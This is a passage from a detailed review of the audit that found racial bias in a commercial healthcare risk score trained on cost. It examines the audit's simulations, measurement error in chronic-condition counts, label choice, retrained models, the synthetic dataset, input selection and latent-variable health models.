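For example, suppose three White patients just above the threshold have 1, 2 and 4 conditions, and three Black patients just below it have 5, 3 and 4. Within each of the first two pairs, the patients swap places. The third pair is equally sick, so the swapping stops.

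At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The top 3% of the sample is about 3,000 patient-years, so roughly 860 places would go from White to Black patients. The chance of automatic identification would rise from about 4.5% to 11.7% for Black patients and fall from about 2.8% to 1.8% for White patients. The Black share also rose at every other threshold above the 50th percentile.

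The audit's most quoted result, 46.5%, needs several qualifications, most importantly that the simulation uses hindsight. It ranks patients by the conditions they turned out to have in the year after scoring, which is information no score can include. The models that the researchers later retrained had to predict those conditions, and they changed the racial mix less. The 46.5% therefore measures how far the original selection was from one based on actual illness, and a hospital shouldn't expect to reach it by buying a better score.

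The simulation also treats the count as a complete measure of need, so a patient with well-controlled high blood pressure and an underactive thyroid outranks a patient with severe heart failure alone. The simulation only moves places from White patients to Black patients, so a very sick White patient below the threshold and a healthy White patient above it both stay where they are. The result shows the racial gap at the margin, but it is not the best possible allocation of places.

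The size of the effect may also depend on how the simulation makes the swaps. A simulation that works outward from the threshold and stops at the first equally sick pair will make fewer swaps than one that searches the whole list. Mullainathan's undated slides, *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, describe the same kind of swap but report an increase from 17.7% to 36.1%, not 46.5%. They also give the gap in chronic illnesses at the threshold as 28% instead of 26.3%, and explain neither difference. Even 36.1% is about double the original share, so the conclusion that many places were affected still holds, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat 46.5% as a precise estimate.

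### Is the condition count a fair check?

The audit measures illness by counting chronic conditions, and this count, like cost, is a recorded outcome. A condition is counted only if a doctor diagnoses it and someone records the diagnosis, and both depend on access to care. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), which reanalyzes data from the audit, calls the count an imperfect target for this reason and cites a review of how often common chronic diseases go undiagnosed.

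This weakness probably means the audit understates the gap. By the gap identity, if doctors miss more conditions per person in Black patients than in White patients, the true gap is larger than the recorded one. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 recorded conditions and White patients 3.8. If doctors recorded 80% of Black patients' conditions and 90% of White patients', the true averages would be 6.0 and 4.2, a gap of 1.8 instead of 1.0. Even if doctors recorded 90% in both groups, the true gap would be 1.1, because Black patients have more conditions to miss.

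If Black patients with four recorded conditions have more undiagnosed illness than White patients with the same number, they are sicker than their records suggest, and the spending gap between equally sick patients must also be larger than $1,801.

For the finding to be entirely spurious, the records would have to be much more complete for Black patients than for White patients, capturing, for example, every condition in Black patients but only 79% of those in White patients. An error of that size and direction seems unlikely because Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits. However, the records could have been somewhat more complete for Black patients for at least two reasons.

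Where patients got care may have affected how many of their conditions were recorded. Hospitals often list many of a patient's conditions when they bill for a stay, and Black patients had more stays than White patients (0.13 a year, compared with 0.09) and more emergency visits. The audit took costs from insurance claims, which include care from other providers, but took diagnoses from the hospital's own electronic records. White patients had higher specialist costs, and if much of that care was outside the hospital, its records may have missed some of their diagnoses.

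These errors would affect both of the audit's main results, because the illness gap at equal scores and the cost gap at equal illness rely on the same count. If the count overstated illness in Black patients, they would appear sicker at a given score and appear to have lower costs at a given level of illness. The two results therefore corroborate each other less than they seem to.

The argument about direction also fails if the count is accurate but measures the wrong thing. Black patients had more recorded conditions in total, but less hypothyroidism (5% compared with 9%) and slightly less arrhythmia and cancer. About 0.40 of the 0.70 extra conditions per person came from high blood pressure (44% compared with 29%), uncomplicated diabetes (22% compared with 8%) and obesity (18% compared with 7%). If these conditions need less management than the ones that were more common in White patients,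 the count exaggerates the gap in need. But Black patients also had more kidney failure (7% compared with 3%) and more complicated diabetes (7% compared with 2%), which both need a great deal of care.

Blood pressure and laboratory results help with these problems because they don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis or a coder's habits. If Black patients had longer lists of conditions only because their conditions were coded more thoroughly, we would not expect them to have worse readings at the same score. The readings also reflect how severe a condition is, which the count of conditions does not.

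Blood pressure and HbA1c results depend on who gets tested. Clinics measure blood pressure at most visits, but doctors order HbA1c mainly for patients who have diabetes or might have it. If doctors wait for clearer signs of disease before testing Black patients, the average result among those tested will overstate that group's blood sugar. HbA1c can also differ by race at the same glucose level. The blood pressure gap is therefore better evidence than the HbA1c gap, even though the researchers associate it with a smaller difference in mortality.

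The evidence that Black patients were sicker at the same score is strong, but the 26.3% estimate of the difference is less certain, and the true figure may well be higher.

### What if cost was the right target?

Someone could accept all of these findings and still deny that the score was biased. The hospital shared the financial risk of its patients' care, and the program was partly meant to save money. The score came close to satisfying sufficiency for cost, so if cost was the target outcome, the difference in illness is irrelevant.

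Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice to predict cost reasonable, and acknowledge that the patients with the highest future costs could benefit most from care management. Predicting cost was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used scores, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Nonprofit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies build similar scores.

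They reply that total cost is a poor target even for saving money. According to the evidence they cite, care management works mainly by preventing acute crises that put patients in the hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital trying to save money therefore needs to know how much spending the program could prevent. A patient with an expensive planned operation next year has a high predicted cost, but a care manager can do little about it. Spending on emergency visits and hospital stays would be a better label, and Black patients had more of both.

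This reply works for care management because of how the programs save money. It would not apply to an insurer that uses a score to forecast next year's bills, because total cost is then the target outcome and there is no measurement error to worry about. Whether a label is right therefore depends on how the score will be used. In *Diagnosing bias in data-driven algorithms for healthcare*, Wiens, Price and Sjoding (2020) conclude from the audit that developers should think carefully about their labels.

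### Need and benefit

A harder objection to both cost and condition counts is that the program should presumably go to the patients it would help most, who may not be the sickest. A care manager might be unable to help a patient with six advanced conditions but might help a patient with only uncontrolled diabetes avoid an amputation.

Finding the patients who would benefit most is a problem of causal inference, because it requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the program. Health systems avoid this by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit the most. In *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, lecture slides for an MIT economics course, Autor (2025) identifies this as the key assumption that turns the choice of patients into a pure prediction problem. The audit relies on this assumption too. It compares Black and White patients on need because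 the score was supposed to predict need, but it has no data on whether the program helps a Black patient more or less than a White patient with the same score.

Even if the assumption fails for some patients, the racial comparison holds as long as the extra illness among Black patients at the same score is the kind that care management can improve. The blood pressure and HbA1c results suggest that it is, because uncontrolled blood pressure and blood sugar are treatable. Obermeyer and colleagues also single out patients with severe diabetes as likely to benefit greatly.

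But the causes of the gap between spending and illness could also affect how much the program helps. If patients spend less because they can't get time off work or don't trust the hospital, the same obstacles may keep them from using the program. Having a dedicated nurse may also help these patients more than it helps others, because the nurse can deal with those obstacles. Only a study that compares the program's effects in the two groups, ideally a randomized trial, could settle this. Until then, the audit supports the claim that the score passed over sicker Black patients, but not an estimate of how much health they lost as a result.

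### One hospital, insured patients

The evidence comes from a single academic hospital, and nearly 90% of the sample was White. Spending depends on local doctors, prices and travel distances, so the $1,801 gap is unlikely to be the same elsewhere. It might be much smaller at a hospital where most patients of every race are poor, and larger where many patients are uninsured, because lack of insurance would add another barrier that affects some groups more than others.

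There is better reason to think that the general pattern is common. The manufacturer designed the score for national use, the cost label was standard in the industry, and the manufacturer later found the same kind of gap in its own national data. But those data covered only commercially insured patients, so they aren't evidence about uninsured or publicly insured people.

Evidence from other populations is scarce, partly because developers often check cost models only against cost. *Prediction of non-emergent acute care utilization and cost among patients receiving Medicaid* (2024) covers Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. To look for bias in its cost predictions, the study compared predicted and observed monthly costs by race and ethnicity. The care-management score had already passed essentially the same check.

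### The synthetic dataset

The original data are protected health information, so Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish them. They instead released their code and a synthetic dataset made with the R package synthpop. The package fits statistical models to real records and draws artificial patients from those models. No row corresponds to a real person, but averages and relationships between variables should be close to those in the original.

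The dataset has 48,784 rows, close to the number of patients in the study but about half the number of patient-years. According to *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, it includes age, sex, race, current and future health, and past and future spending. That paper used 150 of the dataset's variables to train a new cost model and treated having at least three chronic diseases in the following year as the true label, which sets aside the doubts about condition counts.

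Researchers can use the synthetic data to repeat the audit's main analyses and train their own models, but they can't rebuild the manufacturer's score. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* notes that, to protect patients' privacy, Obermeyer and colleagues withheld the inputs needed to retrain it. A model trained on the synthetic data is therefore a substitute, and its errors may differ from the commercial product's.

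Synthetic data can also lose patterns that the fitted models missed, especially in small subgroups such as Black patients with very high scores. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* tested for distortion by running synthpop again on the released data and recalculating its results. The error rates it studied changed by no more than one percentage point. This is reassuring about those rates, but the test compared two synthetic datasets. Only a comparison with the original records could show what the first round of synthesis changed.

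The most serious limit of the released data is that researchers can't verify the audit outcome, its condition counts. With real records, they could read patients' charts to look for missed diagnoses or invite a sample of patients for blood tests, but artificial patients have no charts and can't be tested. Researchers therefore have to accept the counts with whatever differential measurement error the hospital's records contained.

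## Retraining the care-management score with new labels or fewer inputs

If cost was the wrong training label for the care-management score, a model trained on a better label should select different patients. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three new models on data from the same hospital. The models differed only in the outcome they predicted.

### Three models with the same inputs

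The three training labels were:

- total cost in the following year
- avoidable cost, meaning spending on emergency visits and hospital stays in that year
- the number of chronic conditions that flared up in that year

All three models used the same inputs, which again left out race. They were trained on a random two-thirds of the data and tested on the other third. The first label is the one the manufacturer used, but the commercial score was developed on national data. Training a new cost model on the hospital's own patients allowed a fair comparison with the models trained on the other two labels.

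The table shows what the top 3% of patients under each model accounted for.

| Training label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A random 3% of patients would account for about 3% of each outcome, and about 11.9% of them would be Black. As expected, each model did best on the label it was trained on. The Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first row to the last. If the held-out third had the same racial mix as the whole sample, a Black patient's chance of being in the top group rose from about 3.5% to 6.7%, while a White patient's fell from about 2.9% to 2.5%.

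The paper gives standard errors of 0.3 percentage points for the Black shares. These look small for a top group of only about 1,000 patient-years, but even errors several times larger couldn't explain a difference of 12.6 points.

Black patients made up a smaller share of the patients selected by the new cost model (14.1%) than of those selected by the commercial score (17.7%), although both predict total cost. Training data and other details of a model can therefore shift the racial mix by a few percentage points even when the label stays the same. A hospital that refits a cost score to its own patients to improve it could also end up selecting fewer Black patients.

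Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, repeated the experiment on the synthetic dataset using ordinary linear regression and got similar results. The top 3%'s share of each outcome varied by less than 5 percentage points between models, while the Black share of that group varied by more than 10.

They also compared the effect of changing the label with the effect of changing the model. For each label, they counted how many patients in the top group would be dropped by at least one linear model that was almost as accurate as the best one. They then did the same for different weighted averages of the three labels' predictions. Changing the labels could drop far more patients than changing the model for any single label, though some patients stayed in the top group under every weighting.

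### The test for label choice bias

Obermeyer and colleagues use the term *label choice bias* for the difference in who is selected that comes from training on one label instead of another. Let R be a score trained on one label and R′ a score trained on another, with the threshold t set so that both select groups of about the same size. There is no label choice bias by race if

P(Black | R > t) = P(Black | R′ > t).

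The researchers present this test as an analogue of their calibration test, but its formula doesn't include an outcome, so it can show that the choice of label matters but not which label is better. At this hospital, hypothyroidism was more common in White patients, so a model trained to predict it would probably select fewer Black patients than a model trained on diabetes. The two models would fail the test, but the hospital couldn't use the result to decide which disease its program should address. Equal shares don't prove that a label is good either, since two models can select the same number of Black patients but different individuals. The case for preferring chronic conditions to cost therefore depends on the earlier argument that chronic conditions are closer to what the program is for.

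### What a hospital gives up

Switching from the cost label to the conditions label reduced the top group's share of total costs from 16.5% to 12.1%. Given an average cost of about $7,650 per patient-year, the average selected patient would cost roughly $42,000 under the cost label and $31,000 under the conditions label. The average number of active conditions would rise from about 4.5 to 6.3.

Obermeyer and colleagues call the models' performance "notably similar", which is generous given these differences. But the top group's share of avoidable costs, which care management is best placed to reduce, hardly changed (18.7% under the cost label and 18.2% under the conditions label). Switching to the conditions label would therefore mostly leave out spending that the hospital's care managers had little chance of preventing.

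The avoidable-cost model is an even clearer improvement for a hospital that wants to save money. Compared with the total-cost model, its top group accounted for more avoidable costs and chronic conditions and included more Black patients. It did worse only on total cost. Choosing between avoidable costs and chronic conditions as the label is harder, because each model did better on the outcome it was trained to predict, and the hospital would have to decide which outcome matters more.

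### Doctors' decisions

Doctors helped decide who enrolled in the program, so they could correct the commercial score's errors. About 1,300 patient-years, or 1.3% of the sample, were enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this group with four simulated groups of the same size.

| How the 1.3% were chosen | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
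| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random within each percentile of the commercial score | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions within each percentile of the commercial score | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The second and third rows keep the actual enrollment rate in each percentile of the commercial score and change only which patients are enrolled. The random version simulates doctors following the score and otherwise ignoring differences between patients. In it, Black patients make up 18.3% of those enrolled, which is not significantly different from their actual share (P = 0.83).

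The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the score's bias, but the data are equally consistent with no correction. The paper's table of patient characteristics lists the program's Black share as 18.2% instead of 19.2%, which would remove the difference.

The third row is useful for a hospital that can't replace its vendor's score. Reordering patients with similar scores by their predicted number of conditions raised the Black share from 18.3% to 26.9%, about four-fifths of the increase from ranking everyone by predicted conditions alone.

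Doctors' judgment may not explain the whole gap, because enrollment also depended on where patients received primary care, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had continuous insurance. The simulations did not apply these restrictions, so they could give places to people the program would not have accepted.

The restrictions may also help explain why enrolled patients accounted for a smaller share of costs than randomly chosen patients with the same scores. Doctors might have passed over patients with high costs that a care manager couldn't reduce, or the program might have lowered spending. But the enrolled patients were no sicker by the condition count, so there is little sign that doctors used their discretion to find patients with the most illnesses.

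### The manufacturer's national data

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure of bias, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. If a tenth of the patients were Black, that would be about 0.13 extra conditions per Black patient. The gap at the hospital's 97th percentile was much larger, at one condition per person, but most people in a national insurance dataset are far healthier than the hospital's patients at that percentile.

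The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label, future cost, with an index that combined a prediction of health with a prediction of cost. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The experiment used past data, so we can't tell from it whether the product changed in use.

The result is encouraging because the fix was simple. The developers needed a dataset that contained diagnoses as well as bills, which most insurers have. They didn't need to add race to the inputs or impose a fairness constraint during training.

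Whoever builds an index has to choose how much weight to give each component. Watson-Daniels and colleagues used the three models they had trained on the synthetic data to search for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%. They arrived at 0.05 for total cost, 0 for avoidable cost and 0.95 for chronic conditions. The combined score still found patients with high values on each outcome reasonably well. But the search maximized the number of Black patients selected, which is different from finding the sickest patients of any race. A developer could justify the weights better by stating the program's goal, or could use a statistical model that estimates health from several measures.

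### Checking a label with its own measure

A weakness of the 84% reduction is that the manufacturer measured it by counting chronic conditions, and the new label also includes a measure of health. A score trained partly on health is likely to do well on a similar health measure, whether or not that measure is fair. The original score passed the test on cost for the same reason, since cost was the label it was trained to predict.

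Testing the model on separate patients doesn't solve this problem. It keeps memorization of the training data from inflating the model's measured accuracy, but if doctors miss more illness in Black patients, that illness will be missing from the test data too.

Suppose again that doctors recorded 80% of Black patients' conditions and 90% of White patients', so that the true averages at the hospital's 97th percentile were 6.0 for Black patients and 4.2 for White patients. A new label that cut the recorded gap by 84% might give recorded averages of 4.38 and 4.22. The true averages would then be about 5.5 and 4.7, so the gap in actual illness would have fallen from 1.8 conditions to 0.8, a reduction of 56% rather than 84%.

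In this example, the new label is an improvement, but the audit overstates it. The audit could instead understate the improvement if records were more complete for Black patients.

A more convincing check would use an outcome that had no part in the new label. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the blood pressure and laboratory results of Black and White patients with equal commercial scores, and a developer could run the same comparison with the new score. Similar blood pressure at equal new scores would be evidence that the improvement was not limited to diagnosis codes.

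The three-label experiment offers a partial check of this kind. The avoidable-cost model's top group accounted for 13.0% of conditions, compared with 10.5% for the total-cost model's. This improvement is not circular, because the avoidable-cost model was not trained to predict the condition count. The evidence for the conditions model is weaker, because its top group accounted for no more avoidable costs than the total-cost model's. But avoidable cost is an imperfect test, since some patients who need emergency care don't get it.

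### When an extra input makes a score worse

Developers who have no better label can still change the inputs. If the label is biased, including every input that improves prediction can make the score worse, even though this is the usual advice.

Mhasawade and colleagues demonstrated the problem by using the synthetic data to predict cost with a lasso model, a form of linear regression that drops weak inputs. When the model did not include race, White patients at the 55th percentile of the score had higher costs than Black patients at that percentile, but the Black patients had more chronic conditions. An auditor who trusted the cost data might conclude that the score favored Black patients and try to correct it by adding race. When the researchers did so, costs at the 55th percentile became equal, but the gap in chronic conditions grew. Black patients tended to cost less than White patients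 with similar records, so the model with race gave them lower scores.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel give a general condition for when to leave an input out in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. As before, let T be the target outcome and Y the training label. Let X be the inputs that the developer will certainly keep, and W the input that might be dropped. The two candidate scores are the best predictions of the label with and without W:

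R₁ = E[Y | X, W] and R₀ = E[Y | X].

The theorem states that the difference in their average squared error on the target outcome is

E[(R₁ − T)²] − E[(R₀ − T)²] = {E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, W)]} − 2E[Cov(R₁, T | X)].

If the left side is positive, the larger model is worse. The part in braces is the improvement in predicting the label from adding W, and it is never negative. The covariance at the end measures whether, among people with the same X, those with higher scores from the larger model also tend to have higher values of the target outcome. If the average covariance is zero or negative, the larger model predicts the target outcome worse than the smaller one unless the two scores are identical.

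In this formula, improving the prediction of the label counts against W. If an input strongly affects the score but doesn't also predict the target outcome well, its effect on the score is mostly error.

This is easiest to see when the larger model is linear in W. Suppose that, among patients with the same diagnoses, each extra $1,000 of spending last year predicts $400 more spending next year. Suppose also that we could measure need as the cost of the care a patient ought to receive, and that the same $1,000 predicts only $100 more need. The theorem implies that the developer should drop past spending, because its relationship with need is less than half as strong as its relationship with the label. If the $1,000 predicted $300 more need, the developer should keep past spending. The researchers' corollary covers the clearest case, in which W is unrelated to the target outcome or is related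 to it in the opposite direction from the label.

### How an input can point the wrong way

An input can improve a model's predictions of the label while worsening its predictions of the target outcome. The researchers explain this with an example from policing. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer offenses, because it takes fewer offenses there to reach the same number of arrests. If neighborhood has little effect on behavior, that person is also less likely to offend in the future. But heavy policing makes another arrest more likely. A model that uses neighborhood to predict arrests will therefore give a higher score to the person who is less likely to offend.

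Access to care could work the same way in health data. Suppose two patients each have three recorded conditions, but one sees specialists easily and the other rarely gets an appointment. The second patient is more likely to have an undiagnosed fourth condition, but the first will probably cost more next year. A cost model with an input that indicates good access will give the first patient the higher score, even though that patient is probably healthier.

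This argument depends on the label error being systematic. The supplement to *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* proves that adding inputs can't make the best prediction worse if the label equals the target outcome plus random error unrelated to any of the inputs. Label errors from missed diagnoses and unequal spending usually aren't random in this way.

A developer needs to know how W relates to the target outcome, but the data usually don't include that outcome. The researchers suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people. The group might be too small to train a model but large enough to compare two sets of inputs.

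Where even that is impossible, they suggest simulating the target outcome under a range of plausible assumptions. They did this for 25,918 felony arrests, using real data on rearrests and simulated data on reoffending. Leaving out the location of the arrest improved predictions of reoffending if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests. It made predictions worse if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Developers can't learn from the simulation which assumption is true, but they can see what the decision to include location depends on.

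### The test on health data

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used the synthetic care-management data to test the effect of leaving out inputs. They trained two models to predict future cost. The larger used 150 inputs, including age, sex, race, current health and past spending. The smaller used only the 128 inputs that described current health. They then counted how many of each model's selected patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

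At every program size considered, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients. It also selected more Black patients. The label was still cost, but without past spending or demographics, the model could predict cost only from patients' health. Two patients with the same diagnoses and test results got the same score even if one had much higher past bills.

The test removed 22 inputs together, so it doesn't show that each one was harmful. Age, for example, is related to future illness, and a model that kept age but dropped past spending might have done even better. A developer could test different combinations with a trustworthy outcome to judge them by.

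The choice of outcome also favored the smaller model, which relied entirely on current health. Chronic diseases tend to last, so current diagnoses predict next year's diagnoses well. If doctors missed a disease in both years, neither the score nor the test would register it. The experiment shows that more inputs can make a cost score worse at finding recorded illness, which is enough to refute the advice to include everything, but it is weaker evidence about unrecorded illness.

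Dropping inputs is also a less direct remedy than replacing the label. With fewer inputs, a model trained on cost still gives more weight to expensive conditions, even if they need little day-to-day management. If the hospital has usable data on patients' health, it would usually make more sense to train on those data and then consider which inputs to keep.

### Comparing labels before deployment

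*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called AEquity for developers who want to detect a bad label before building a full model. It compares how hard it is for a computer to learn the patterns in each of two groups' data.

The method uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. For choosing a label, it works roughly as follows:

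1. Take a small sample with equal numbers of patients from each group.
2. Use one of the candidate labels to divide the patients into high-risk and low-risk categories.
3. Within a category, train an autoencoder on each group's data and measure how the reconstruction error falls as the number of patients grows.
4. Turn the shape of this curve into a single value for each group, the AEq value, which is the base-2 logarithm of an estimated sample size.
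5. Repeat for the other labels, and choose the one with the smallest difference between groups.

A higher AEq value means a group's data are harder to learn from. If a label picks out similar patients in both groups, the two groups' values should be close.

Gulamali and colleagues applied the method to 1,024 patients from the care-management data, half of them Black and half White. Among high-risk patients, the racial difference in AEq was 0.47 when the label was total cost (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.4 between the two estimated sample sizes. The difference was also statistically significant for avoidable cost. For active chronic conditions, it was not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). The results therefore supported using active chronic conditions, the label Obermeyer and colleagues had argued for, and the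 method needed only about 3% of the data.

Among low-risk patients, significant differences remained for all three labels, although the difference was smallest for chronic conditions. The researchers suggest that changing the label might not fix other problems in the data, such as too few patients from one group or more varied illness within that group.

The confidence intervals for total cost and chronic conditions don't overlap, so the contrast between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The contrast is harder to interpret, because AEq measures how complex patients' data are, not how sick the patients are. A label could select White patients with four conditions and Black patients with five. If both groups' data were equally easy to compress, the AEq difference would be zero even though Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. A good label could also produce a large difference if the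 two groups had different diseases.

The researchers also already knew which label previous work had found to be biased when they tested AEquity here. A stronger test would use several datasets for which the researchers didn't know the answers, and count how often the method identified the right label. Until someone does this, a developer could reasonably use a large AEq difference as a reason to investigate a label, but a small one is not good evidence that the label is fair.

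The method also selects only from the labels it is given. If doctors miss more illness in one group, every label based on their diagnoses may be distorted, and the one with the smallest AEq difference may still be a poor measure of health. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that fixing a systematically distorted label may require new, gold-standard labels, which take time, money and medical expertise to collect.

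## Two reanalyses of the released data: health as a latent variable, and the effect of enrollment

*Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2021) combines several flawed measures of health into a single estimate, so a developer who distrusts every available label doesn't have to pick just one. The paper is the published version of *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* and uses the synthetic care-management data. A second team used the same data to study how enrolling a patient in the program may change the costs and diagnoses that an audit relies on.

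### Health as a latent variable

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from several imperfect measures. Psychologists, for example, infer mathematical ability from answers to many test questions. Boeschoten and colleagues treat health the same way. Their measures, called indicators, are eight outcomes from the year after scoring: the number of active chronic conditions, total cost, avoidable cost, blood pressure, HbA1c, LDL cholesterol, creatinine and hematocrit.

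The model has two parts. Let T be how ill a patient is, and let A be 1 for White patients and 0 for Black patients. The first equation predicts illness from the previous year's records:

T = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + gA + u.

The X's are inputs such as age and earlier diagnoses, g is the difference in illness between White and Black patients with the same inputs, and u is the part of illness that the inputs can't predict. The second part has one equation for each indicator:

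Yⱼ = cⱼ + λⱼT + eⱼ.

The loading λⱼ is how much indicator j changes when illness increases by one unit, and eⱼ is the indicator's error. Statisticians call this a MIMIC model, for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". It assumes that the inputs affect the indicators only through T, that every relationship is linear, and that the errors follow a normal distribution, so the researchers took logarithms of skewed outcomes such as cost.

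A computer estimates all the equations together by searching for the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. The risk score is the value of T that the first equation predicts.

### How the model learns from correlations

The model can estimate the loadings without observing T because it assumes *conditional independence*. Among equally ill patients, one indicator carries no information about another:

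P(Y₁, Y₂ | T) = P(Y₁ | T) × P(Y₂ | T).

Any correlation between two indicators must then come from illness. If we rescale T and the indicators to have a variance of 1, the correlation between indicators 1 and 2 is the product of their loadings, λ₁λ₂. Suppose three indicators have correlations of 0.48 (1 and 2), 0.40 (1 and 3) and 0.30 (2 and 3). Then λ₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so λ₁ is 0.8, and the other two loadings are 0.6 and 0.5. An indicator that correlates strongly with all the others gets a high loading.

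The assumption is doubtful for these eight indicators. Avoidable cost is part of total cost, so an unnecessary hospital stay raises both. The hospital may also record more of the patient's conditions during the stay. The model would attribute these correlations to illness, so its latent variable could partly measure how much hospital care people use.

### The rebuilt score and the remaining gap

Nobody can recompute the commercial score from the released data, so Boeschoten and colleagues built a substitute. They used a lasso model to find the inputs that best predicted the released scores. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.82, where 1 would mean that both put the patients in the same order. Even with a correlation this high, the top 3% under one score can still include many patients who are not in the top 3% under the other.

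The team used the selected inputs to build two more scores. For the first, they trained a model to predict cost with race as an input, then computed every patient's score as if the patient were Black. Race therefore affected the estimated weights, but patients whose records differed only in race got the same score. For the second, they did the same with the latent model, estimating it on half the data and scoring the other half.

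They then measured how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score, averaged over the whole range of scores.

| Score | Extra conditions in Black patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt score | 0.963 | 0.864 to 1.063 |
| Cost score corrected for race | 0.577 | 0.478 to 0.677 |
| Latent health score | 0.051 | −0.012 to 0.113 |

Correcting the cost score for race removed only 40% of the gap. The correction removes the difference in cost between Black and White patients with the same inputs, but the weights on those inputs are still chosen to predict cost, so illnesses that are cheap to treat still add little to the score. If last year's spending is an input, the corrected score also retains the effect of any earlier shortfall in care, because the correction compares patients with equal past spending.

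The latent score removed about 95% of the gap in chronic conditions, but the number of chronic conditions is one of the eight indicators used to train the model. A measure left out of the label, such as blood pressure, would give a stronger test, as it would for the manufacturer's new index.

Giving everyone the same race also serves a different aim from sufficiency. It guarantees that patients with the same inputs get the same score. But if Black patients are sicker than White patients with the same inputs, the score leaves out that difference (g in the first equation). The latent score can satisfy sufficiency for T only if g is close to zero.

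### Differential item functioning

An indicator can also read differently by race among equally ill people. Researchers who study educational tests call this *differential item functioning*, or DIF. A math question about baseball has DIF if students who know the sport answer it correctly more often than equally able students who don't. In the health model, DIF is a form of differential measurement error, and an extra term represents it:

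Yⱼ = cⱼ + λⱼT + δⱼA + eⱼ.

Here δⱼ is the average difference in indicator j between White and Black patients with the same T. For the logarithm of cost, Boeschoten and colleagues estimated δ at 0.198, which means that White patients' care cost 21.9% more than that of equally ill Black patients (95% confidence interval 18.7% to 25.2%). Adding the term made the model fit the held-out data significantly better.

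The original audit's two estimates of the spending gap, $1,801 and $1,144 a year, imply that White patients cost roughly 31% or 18% more, so the two analyses give similar results. This agreement supports the calculation, but both analyses depend on the same hospital's records.

The researchers repeated the procedure for the other seven indicators. For avoidable cost, δ was only −0.052, so White patients' avoidable costs were about 5% lower at equal health. This supports the earlier case for avoidable cost as a better label than total cost. The other indicators are harder to rank because they are in different units. A small δ for creatinine, for instance, may just reflect small creatinine values.

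In the paper's text, a positive δ means a higher value for White patients, but in the table caption it means a higher value for Black patients. The text's definition is more plausible because it implies that Black patients had higher blood pressure and lower hematocrit at equal health, which matches the pattern in the audit. The caption's definition would reverse both differences.

If the text's reading is right, White patients also had 0.453 *more* recorded conditions than equally ill Black patients, as expected if doctors missed more illness in Black patients. The latent score's near-zero gap in recorded conditions would then understate the true gap. At the same score, Black patients have 0.051 more recorded conditions, and the records would understate their illness by 0.453 conditions relative to White patients. By the gap identity, the true gap would be about 0.50 conditions, assuming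 both estimates use the same scale. Boeschoten and colleagues draw a more favorable conclusion, that a fair score did not require an adjustment for DIF.

### When all the indicators share an error

The latent model can detect an unfair indicator only if that indicator is inconsistent with the others. The table shows a made-up example with three indicators. In group a, each unit of illness adds one recorded condition, $2,000 in annual cost and two abnormal test results. Both groups have an average true illness of 4.

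| | Recorded conditions | Annual cost | Abnormal results on file | Illness according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 4 | $8,000 | 8 | 4 |
| Group b, if only cost is too low | 4 | $6,000 | 8 | 4, with DIF in cost |
| Group b, if all three are too low | 3 | $6,000 | 6 | 3, with no DIF |

In the middle row, the conditions and test results show that group b is as ill as group a, and only cost differs. A model with a DIF term for cost therefore estimates the groups' relative health correctly. In the last row, a quarter of group b's illness is never seen by a doctor, so it produces no diagnosis, bill or test result. All three indicators fall together, which makes group b look healthier than group a in the model's estimates.

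No test of the model's fit can reveal this mistake, because a healthier group with complete records would produce the same data. Collecting more indicators of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more certain. For example, a patient who can't get an appointment is missing from diagnoses, prescriptions and clinic visits alike, so a developer who used these as three separate indicators would repeat the same error.

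The same ambiguity limits the DIF estimates. If we raise everyone's illness in group b by k and subtract λⱼk from each of that group's indicator equations, every predicted value stays the same, so the data can't determine all the δ's at once. The analyst has to assume that at least one indicator has no DIF, much as an auditor has to assume that a second outcome has no unequal error.

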